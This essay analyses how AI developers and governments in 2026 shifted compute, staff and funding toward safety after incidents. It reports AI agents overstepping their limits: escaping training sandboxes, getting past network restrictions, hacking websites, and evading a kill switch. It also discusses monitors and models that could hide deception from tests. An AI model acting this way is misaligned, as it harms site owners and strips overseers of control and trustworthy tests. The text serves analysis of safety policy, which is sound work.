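The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of its diligence, because a company that searches its records will find more than one that doesn't. Anthropic's decision to conduct a review counts in its favour, although the incidents it found do not. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whose agents are responsible. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found agents trying to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents in earlier cases, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

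### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran agents' code during training, then restored it with many restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI reports that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running experiments on its new model, Astra, were used to test the new safety and security measures.

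On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the company was acting on a danger its own tests had revealed.

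OpenAI's response is some evidence against Karnofsky's worry that safety thresholds lead companies to understate what their models can do. The company imposed restrictions while the evidence was still preliminary, although its staff could have waited for clearer results and had a strong commercial reason to decide that Astra fell just short of "critical".

The restrictions did not keep Astra from customers for long. OpenAI restarted its large frontier reinforcement learning run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The run had been on hold for less than six weeks, even if the hold began as early as 20 July. OpenAI released Astra six days after the restart. The model came from the company's largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 chips. Greg Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as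 GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI's other research continued throughout the pauses. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when most of the restrictions applied. That number could rise even if total computing fell, since researchers might replace one large run with many small ones. But chip use also held up in the week after 7 August, as most of the computing that Astra lost went to other models. The pauses therefore delayed particular models more than they slowed OpenAI's research as a whole.

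A longer interruption began in September, after an agent in a training run got past network restrictions. OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, the Associated Press and Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In its post of 18 November, OpenAI still gave the model as an example of one it was holding back.

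OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will accept a commercial loss. The company had already paid to develop the model, which could have started earning money within weeks. The decision is also one of the few publicly known cases in 2026 in which staff warnings appear to have stopped a release. But holding back a product doesn't by itself move anyone to alignment work, and OpenAI could have used the chips intended for the new model to serve other customers or run capabilities experiments.

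### The compute OpenAI moved

In August, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted by thezvi. He said training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which is a broader reason than the need to repair weak barriers. In September, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, reportedly put the shift at 5 to 10% of compute in an interview with MIT Technology Review.

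The shift would be worth $2.5–5 billion a year at OpenAI's planned 2026 spending if Chen meant all of the company's compute, and about half as much if he meant only compute for research and development. Either amount would be much larger than what the Superalignment team reportedly received. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the shift went to alignment research, how much went to monitoring, or what the starting share was.

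Monitoring alone could account for much of such a shift. In August OpenAI estimated that its monitors needed roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they checked, though this varied widely between types of work. The estimate applies only to monitored inference, although the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, could suggest that it covers all of the company's compute. For example, $1 million of monitored inference needs about $200,000 of monitoring. If the monitored inference made up a fifth of OpenAI's total compute, the monitors would use another 4% of the total, which is most of a 5% shift but less than half of a 10% one.

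Monitors contribute to safety because they can catch an agent before it does harm, but researchers learn less from them about how to build agents that behave safely without monitoring. A company that used most of its extra safety compute on monitors could report that a much higher share of its compute went to safety while doing little more alignment research than before.

One advantage of monitoring over OpenAI's fixed pledge of 2023 is that the compute it uses grows with the amount of work monitored. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. As long as the rule stays in place, more such training means more monitoring, without safety staff having to ask for chips every quarter. OpenAI could still find ways to monitor the same work with less compute, which would be good news if the monitors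 remained as effective.

The company also chose to move safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first, while a significant number of Astra projects remained paused. Giving safety researchers priority when secure capacity was scarce is a small example of what Cotra hopes for.

### Anthropic's transfers of staff

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to safety and security work in August. Later it moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. At the end of November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

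If "dozens" means about 50 and nobody moved twice, these transfers add up to roughly 300 people, or nearly 6% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. Half of them are product engineers, and moving a product engineer can delay a feature or leave a customer waiting but has little direct effect on how fast the next model improves. The later moves are better evidence of a shift away from capabilities work, because they drew on teams that *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes as dedicated to pushing the frontier. Most of the sacrifices Amodei had cited in October reduced Anthropic's sales, but the later moves also reduced its research effort on capabilities.

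The headcount does not show whether AI labour moved too. The researchers may have taken the agents they directed with them to alignment. But Anthropic could just as easily have given those agents and their chips to the people who stayed, in which case capabilities work would have lost some expertise but very little AI labour. To know which happened, outsiders would need to see how the company's compute allocation changed when the researchers moved.

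Some of the new work is on security and some is on alignment, and Anthropic has not published how many of the 100 or more people moved to each. Staff from inference teams, for example, may be particularly useful for protecting model weights because they know how the company stores and runs its models. The transfer could therefore add many people to safety work as a whole but fairly few to alignment.

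### The six-week delay

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz reports that Amodei was willing to postpone the run further.

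The effect of the six-week delay depends on what else slowed down. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. If it kept spending at that rate and two-thirds still went to research and development, R&D compute would come to about $3 billion over six weeks. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If Anthropic's share were the same, the delay would postpone around $300 million of computing and leave the other $2.7 billion available for experiments, agents and training on existing models. The amount postponed could be several times higher, because a pretraining run uses compute at far more than its yearly average rate while it is under way. Even so, much of the company's capabilities research could continue.

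Staff can also use the extra weeks to improve the run. If they find a more efficient training method in December, the January run will produce a better model than the November run would have, and Anthropic will have lost less than six weeks of progress. Rojas notes that the delay did not affect Anthropic's current products. Because most of the company's revenue comes from recent models, any lost sales would come later, when the next model reached customers late.

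A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been ready to spend the next weeks on later stages of training, in which case a gap between runs would have happened anyway. Another reader replied that if the public statement were cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably reveal it. A third argued that by faking a pause, Amodei would lose trust for very little gain.

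These replies make an outright lie unlikely. But a whistleblower can expose a secret training run much more easily than an exaggerated estimate of how long a gap would have been without the safety work. Anthropic could settle the question by letting METR's embedded researchers see the original schedule, the reasons for changing it and how the chips were used in the meantime.

### The 14-day wait

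Anthropic's other step was to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. During that time, safety, alignment and security teams may use the model once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the policy an experiment.

Of the steps Anthropic and OpenAI took in 2026, this comes closest to Cotra's idea of redirecting AI labour, because it gives safety teams the newest model first. How much they gain depends on whether they have the chips and projects to use it. Suppose the model does research for 26 weeks before being replaced, and the company would normally give 6% of that labour to safety. If safety teams used all of the model's labour during the two-week wait, their share over the 26 weeks would rise to about 13%. If they used only their usual amount during the wait, safety would get no more AI labour than before.

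The wait also starts when training ends, so if checks before internal use take ten days, safety teams have the model to themselves for only four. Capabilities researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held some of theirs back. It made four frontier releases that autumn, in the weeks when GPT-6.1 Astra might have been on sale. Google also had an incident, but it does not appear to have announced a pause or a transfer of staff comparable to Anthropic's. It may have moved staff without announcing it.

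PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's conduct. In September, however, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, though he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, 9to5Mac reported, while OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. xAI's head, Elon Musk, later backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but neither his support nor the White House accord committed the company to a pause.

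None of these rivals clearly overtook OpenAI because of its August pause, which ended before Astra's release in early September. The later hold on GPT-6.1 Astra gave them a better chance, and Google was well placed to take it. But Google might have released the same models on the same dates even if OpenAI had never paused, and the number of releases does not show how many customers switched suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at about the same time, which protected each from losing ground to the other.

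The break-ins don't seem to have cost Anthropic much either. In November, less than four months after disclosing the three incidents, it raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. The incidents evidently didn't deter investors. If that is typical, developers have less financial reason to prevent the next incident than one might expect from their warnings to investors.

### How the costs compare

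The steps differ in what the companies gave up and how long the effects last.

| Step | What the company gave up | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Time | Two weeks | Ended in August |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Time | Less than six weeks | Ended on 28 August |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Compute | About 20% of the inference it covers | Continuing requirement |
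| OpenAI's reported reallocation | Compute | 5–10% | Could be reversed at any time |
| OpenAI's second pause in training | Time | Work on its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | Time and sales | One frontier model | Still in force on 18 November |
| Anthropic's transfer in August | Staff | About 150 product engineers | Could be reversed at any time |
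| Anthropic's later transfers | Staff | Dozens, then more than 100 | Under way in early December |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Time | At least six weeks | Planned to end in January |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models | Time | 14 days per frontier model | Experimental |

Most of the delays were meant to last only until the companies had repaired something or met a standard, and then work resumed. Staff and compute moved to safety work can stay there longer, but a manager can move them back without announcing it. OpenAI's monitoring rule and Anthropic's waiting period are the most likely to last, because they apply to each new run or model unless somebody changes them.

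The developers' conduct, as well as these numbers, suggests that they will make real sacrifices. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market while Google was releasing competing models, and Anthropic announced its largest transfer of researchers after Google had released four. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have been tempted to do the opposite. If the hopeful view is right, safety commitments should survive a rival's release, and so far these have. OpenAI is also more credible because it published data showing how little its August restrictions reduced total computing, which a company putting on a show of restraint would have had good reason to leave out.

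However, the companies could hardly avoid much of this work. OpenAI could not keep training agents in a system they had just broken out of, so its two-week pause is weak evidence of whether it would slow down for a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Anthropic's pretraining delay and OpenAI's caution over Astra's cyber capabilities are better evidence on that point, though both came after a summer of embarrassing break-ins.

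David Robinson, who led safety transparency at OpenAI and left in 2026 after more than three years there, thinks the main problem is that the company fixes flaws only once they emerge. He makes this argument in an essay for The Atlantic, described in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, and cites the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in backups so that no single failure leads to disaster. He wrote that he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible.

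Robinson is only one former employee, and OpenAI has since adopted some of what he asks for, including several layers of protection and written safety cases, which set out the argument that a model is safe enough. But if his account of the pace is right and safety staff are already too rushed to change how the company works, giving them thousands of agents will add to what they have to read and check. OpenAI may need to slow capabilities work for longer than two weeks to make good use of the extra labour.

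Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic accept that voluntary steps have limits. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but that the problem needed broader action. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for an industry slowdown on the same day that OpenAI reported how much work its researchers were handing to agents. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi objects that Amodei did not explain how the company would find that out. By the time the evidence was conclusive, the model might already be helping to build its successor.

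The staff transfers will be harder to sustain in January than during the delay. Once pretraining begins, Anthropic will again need the specialists it moved out of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, and the safety projects they joined may still be unfinished. Anthropic could easily justify calling them back one at a time, and outsiders would probably not notice.

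## Whether security work attracts resources more easily than alignment work

If Anthropic's managers want their specialists back in January, the security projects may be harder to interrupt than the alignment ones. A system's owner benefits directly when someone repairs a flaw in it, can test the repair, and is often willing to pay for it. Alignment research protects many people who pay nothing for it, and its success is harder to check.

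Suppose an AI agent finds a flaw that lets an intruder read a company's customer records. An engineer confirms the flaw by carrying out the attack, installs a fix and tries the attack again. If the attack now fails, the engineer has good evidence that the fix works. Now suppose the agent reports that a new training method makes models less likely to deceive their developers. A model that has learned to hide its deception better might pass the same tests as one that has stopped deceiving people. And even if the method works, many of the people it protects won't be the company's customers.

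A company might fund the repair of a security flaw but not an alignment project to prevent harm from a deceptive model, even if both were equally valuable to society. Say each costs $100,000 and prevents $1 million of expected harm. If the company would have suffered half the harm from the security flaw, the repair saves it $500,000. If it would have suffered only a twentieth of the harm from the deceptive model, the alignment project saves it $50,000, half of what the project costs.

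### AI labour already in security

Anthropic has used AI heavily to secure its own systems. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in them, Mathur reports, and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the risk of attacks through suppliers, such as the one in November, when someone inserted a program that steals passwords and other credentials into Microsoft's official Python framework for building agents.

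Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as calling Anthropic's total of 18,000 issues "representative of what AI-driven vulnerability discovery is finding across the industry". Microsoft's figures make that plausible. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month the year before. But Anthropic's total doesn't show how serious the issues were or how much AI labour it took to fix them.

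AI has taken over some of the checking as well. Anthropic built a tool that reads the design of a new internal project and looks for ways to attack it, which saved its application security team most of the time these reviews used to take. Once the team trusted Claude's judgement of risk, it let other teams approve their own projects if Claude rated the risk low enough. This frees people for harder cases, but the security team might never look at a project that Claude wrongly rates as safe.

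### Early and cheaper access for defenders

AI companies have also applied their models to other organisations' security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, according to The Blaze's *Anthropic says its own new model is too dangerous for the public* (2026).

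Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

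OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the company's mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak in September. OpenAI then committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to defenders with few resources, such as water systems, electricity grids, local governments and community banks. It wants them to use the money within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that these organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences.

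Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit will cost OpenAI less than its face value. If running the models costs 30% of the price, the company would spend $300 million, still 40 times the $7.5 million it committed to the Alignment Project for independent research. These figures exclude OpenAI's own alignment research, so they don't compare its total spending on the two fields, but they show a large difference in what it offers outsiders.

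OpenAI may get some of the money back, because a water utility that builds its security work around Daybreak may pay to keep using it when the credits run out. OpenAI already charges government bodies half the commercial price for Daybreak Blue and the full price for Daybreak Red. It also invites security companies to build its models into products they sell. Giving away alignment research brings in no comparable customers, though it may help a company's reputation and recruitment.

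### Finding flaws is easier than repairing them

Anthropic also scans open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The results are much weaker than those from companies repairing their own code. The public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for the year to 2 November:

| Stage | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
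| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported to them. Some reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the final rate should be higher. But maintainers are also short of people. In May, Anthropic said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in about three weeks that month. Anthropic said this was largely because those companies were fixing their own code.

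Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is more critical. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Anthropic had added 4,613 findings since September, but the number marked as fixed had risen by just 15. Garrity also found 1,654 duplicates. His count of fixes is lower than Anthropic's 629, perhaps because details appear in the ledger only after a disclosure period ends. By either count, Anthropic seems to be finding flaws much faster than maintainers can repair them.

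Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they count a bug as real even if its maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic also sends many reports unchecked to maintainers who have agreed to receive them that way, which speeds up disclosure but leaves volunteers to do the checking.

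A patch protects users only once they install it, and publishing one can help attackers work out the flaw. Google found at least one operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. Starting in January, Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Its usual period has been 90 days. The change would warn users sooner but give volunteers less time to prepare a fix.

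Defenders don't have to repair everything at once. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 had reached the US government's incomplete list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A low repair rate would matter much less if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first. AI labour that identifies those flaws and writes reliable patches may therefore be worth more than AI labour that finds thousands more bugs.

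Security teams can also estimate how many flaws remain. If two independent searches of the same program each find 100 flaws, and 20 of these are the same, then the second search found a fifth of the first search's flaws. It probably found about a fifth of all the flaws too, which implies a total of around 500. The estimate will be too low if both searches use similar AI models, which tend to miss the same flaws. Alignment researchers could try the same method with separate teams looking for bad behaviour in a model, but they would first have to agree on what counts as one flaw.

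### Protecting model weights

Preventing the theft of model weights is harder than fixing individual bugs. In its policy proposals, Anthropic says developers should secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company, including well-resourced states, and regularly test their defences. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect the methods behind the models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes other measures, such as blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and giving fewer people and automated accounts access to the weights.

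These restrictions can slow research. An engineer may have to wait for permission to download a tool, or wait for a colleague with the right access to run an experiment for them. If the restrictions slowed a company's research by 5%, it would lose about 18 days of progress a year, more than half of a one-month lead.

In return, the company would be less likely to lose its lead to a thief. Suppose the restrictions cut the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 10%, and a theft would wipe out a 30-day lead. The expected saving is three days, so a company that cared only about its lead would not give up 18 days for them. A criminal group or hostile state could also remove the stolen model's safeguards and use it against people who have no connection with the company. The developer would bear only part of that harm, so it has too little reason to adopt the strongest protection.

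It is also hard to know whether the protection works. A thief can copy the weights without removing the originals, so a company that has detected no theft may have missed one. Experts hired to attack the system can find weaknesses, but a well-funded intelligence agency might still break in even if they can't.

Developers have promised to protect their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies and lists information security among the measures they use. But in March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public and, five days later, accidentally released source code for its coding tool, according to Shazhaev's *What You Can Learn from Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that unauthorised users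 also reached the restricted Mythos model. None of these incidents is known to have exposed model weights, but they show that a company with strong commercial reasons for secrecy can still neglect security.

### Alignment work that pays

Companies have much the same incentives to do some alignment work as they have to fix bugs. Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. Customers would notice a model's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, so Anthropic has commercial reasons to fix it. The company could tighten network controls within weeks, but making a model reliably accept limits is likely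 to take longer.

Commercial demand can also fund monitoring. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which check for misuse of its models without keeping customers' data. This may ease Karnofsky's worry that harm done by models goes unseen because customers demand privacy, though a system built to spot misuse by people could miss a model acting on its own.

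The incentives therefore vary within each field as well as between them.

| Work | Who benefits | How to check success | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a company's own software | The company and its customers | Repeat the attack | The company |
| Fixing open-source software | Everyone who uses it | Repeat the attack | Often volunteers, with some donated AI access |
| Protecting weights from states | The developer and the public | Hard, because a theft may go unnoticed | The developer, perhaps too little |
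| Alignment failures that customers notice | The developer and its customers | Tests and complaints | Customers, through sales |
| Hidden alignment failures | Largely the public | Hard, because a model may behave well only in tests | Developers by choice, and outside funders |

### Where a surge would go first

If AI labour grew suddenly, developers would probably use much of the labour they put toward alignment and security to secure their own systems and products. They already have a backlog of this work and can show investors the results. Securing open-source software and researching hidden misalignment would depend more on donations, regulation or managers who care about them for non-commercial reasons.

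But security may not absorb all of this labour. In a year, outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible bugs Anthropic had found in open-source software. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the rest, excluding those already sent to maintainers unchecked. More agents looking for bugs would only lengthen the queue unless AI also took over most of the checking and repair. Once security teams ran out of useful tasks, their spare agents could work on alignment or capabilities.

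Spending on security first would still reduce some of the danger from misaligned AI. An agent with few permissions and no internet access can do less harm whatever its aims, and a monitor may catch it trying to do harm. But strong barriers could make a developer more willing to use a model whose alignment it can't establish. If the model later became capable enough to get past the barriers, the neglected alignment work would matter a great deal.

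A rising safety share could hide neglect of alignment, as with compute spent on monitors. A company might give 3% of its AI labour to security and 3% to alignment. If it then raises its total safety share from 6% to 15% by spending all the extra labour on security, alignment still gets 3%. Developers should therefore report the two shares separately.

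## Whether governments and foundations would pay for the work themselves

Customers will pay only for alignment work on failures they notice, so someone else may have to pay for research on hidden ones. Governments and charitable foundations are the most likely funders. They could employ more researchers or, as AI improves, buy AI labour, but they now spend very little on either compared with what developers spend on compute.

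### Public budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded government bodies in this field, reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before release and does its own research on alignment and on controlling models that may be misaligned.

The American equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A temporary loan from a government technology fund brought that to about $15 million in the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's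 AI Action Plan. If the United States gave the centre as large a share of its total budget as the UK gives its equivalent, the centre would get $850 million.

OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour. The table shows how long each public budget would cover that spending, with pounds converted at $1.30.

| Budget | Amount per year | OpenAI compute it would pay for |
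|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, before its October 2026 increase | £66 million | 15 hours |
| CAISSI's appropriation | $10 million | Under 2 hours |
| CAISSI under a bill in the House | $20 million | 3.5 hours |
| CAISSI with the funding IFP recommends | $84 million | 15 hours |

A body that tests models needs far less compute than a company that trains them, so these budgets could be enough for testing, but they are far too small to replace the safety work that developers might neglect. Even IFP's larger budget is mostly for people. By IFP's method, roughly $6 million a year would go to compute, which is about what OpenAI spends in an hour.

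The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission, but that number includes lawyers and policy specialists, and only one of the office's units is dedicated to AI safety. Its main task is to enforce the EU's AI Act, not to do alignment research. The Commission funds the office from wider programmes, so its budget is hard to compare with those of the other two.

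### What the new British money is for

In October 2026 the UK announced another £120 million over three years for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This would raise the institute's budget by about 60%, to £106 million a year. The announcement followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents. Two days before it, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government must have planned most of the package earlier, but visible danger seems to have made the spending easier to justify.

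Most of the package went to security. HM Treasury listed £165 million for defences against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber projects, compared with £120 million for the institute, which studies cyber misuse as well as alignment. The Budget four days later added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Governments, like companies, seem to find it easier to fund defences against attacks than research on whether a model has hidden goals.

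Some of the institute's money goes to outside alignment researchers. It says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants, and its Alignment Project offers researchers funding and compute. Greenberg reported that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said the project brings together governments, companies, philanthropists and investors because alignment research is moving too slowly compared with AI development. The £15 million would pay about 55 people for a year at the $350,000 that IFP allows for each technical employee, including overheads. It would run about 560 agents for a year at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

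The institute also has priority access to public computing projects worth more than £1.5 billion, and the UK government has promised it dedicated capacity. But the institute has to share these machines. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that start-ups applied for more than 67 million chip-hours on one of the public systems in three months, enough to run about 7,600 chips for a year. The government responded by doubling the start-ups' allocation. If safety researchers later need thousands of chips at short notice, ministers will have to choose between safety work and companies that promise growth, a choice similar to the one developers face.

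### Why governments are slow

AI companies release new models faster than the American government sets budgets. The administration asked for $27 million for CAISSI in the 2027 financial year, but IFP points out that it prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed how well AI could carry out cyberattacks. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would provide $20 million a year. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, and he proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. His caution would be reasonable for an ordinary agency, but if AI labour grew 25-fold a year, as Forethought's trends imply, a budget could be out of date before the agency received it.

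Hiring is slow as well. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants them to come to government for "tours of duty". IFP bases its estimate on a salary of about $195,000 and says senior researchers would have to earn more than the normal government limit. At IFP's full cost per person, CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than 30 technical staff.

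Buying AI labour could make up for some of this shortage, but governments have trouble buying it too. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that many small bureaucratic hurdles make it harder for governments than for companies to adopt AI. She worries that regulators will be left with "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate have fast cars. IFP reports that in 2026 the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Agencies will struggle to deploy thousands of copies of a model if they can't get approval to use it.

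Money and tools also won't help much if an agency is in disarray. CAISI's director lost his job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of its parent institute has been running it in the meantime. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings. The centre had stopped by November, according to ABC News. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, partly because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

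Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, but it could also let politics determine what the centre reports. For the plan to use AI for safety, the loss of publication is the more serious problem, because outsiders can't tell whether the centre found a danger, missed it or was told to keep quiet. They would also find it harder to judge a larger budget.

### Rivalry between states

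Governments put pressure on each other much as companies do. A government that limits its own AI developers may worry that another country will overtake it, and one that moves public computing from start-ups to safety research gives up some economic advantage. According to NIST, CAISI's mission includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international standards.

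In late September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI, CBS News and the Associated Press reported. His summit with Xi Jinping that month led to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a plan for further talks, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Axios. Another exchange was due by November. By early December the two governments did not appear to have announced any joint limit on AI development or shared funding for alignment research.

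The incident channel could still be valuable. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel doesn't require either country to move any AI labour to safety. Cotra thinks AI could help work out an agreement that suits both countries, though officials would still have to discuss and ratify it. She also says an idea such as slowing AI by treaty takes years to become familiar enough for governments to consider. Talks that achieve little in 2026 might therefore make an agreement possible later, but only if crunch time doesn't come first.

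Rivalry with China is a poor reason to keep safety budgets small, however. The United States might lose its lead by pausing, but not by giving CAISSI another $74 million. The government has found money for other AI projects. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. That is 250 times CAISSI's yearly appropriation, although the commitments to Genesis may cover several years. Britain made a similar choice on a smaller scale. Its Budget gave £140 million more to a fund for promising AI companies and £120 million more to the AI Security Institute.

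### A foundation that buys AI labour

Foundations don't have to win elections or keep up with China, and they can take risks that officials would avoid. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours in October 2025, more than 80% of the grant money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) went to salaries. She suggested that within a few years AI might do the work better than most of the people the foundation funded, and that the foundation should then spend most of its money on access to models or on renting chips to run them. It might keep billions of dollars ready for crunch time and spend them very quickly.

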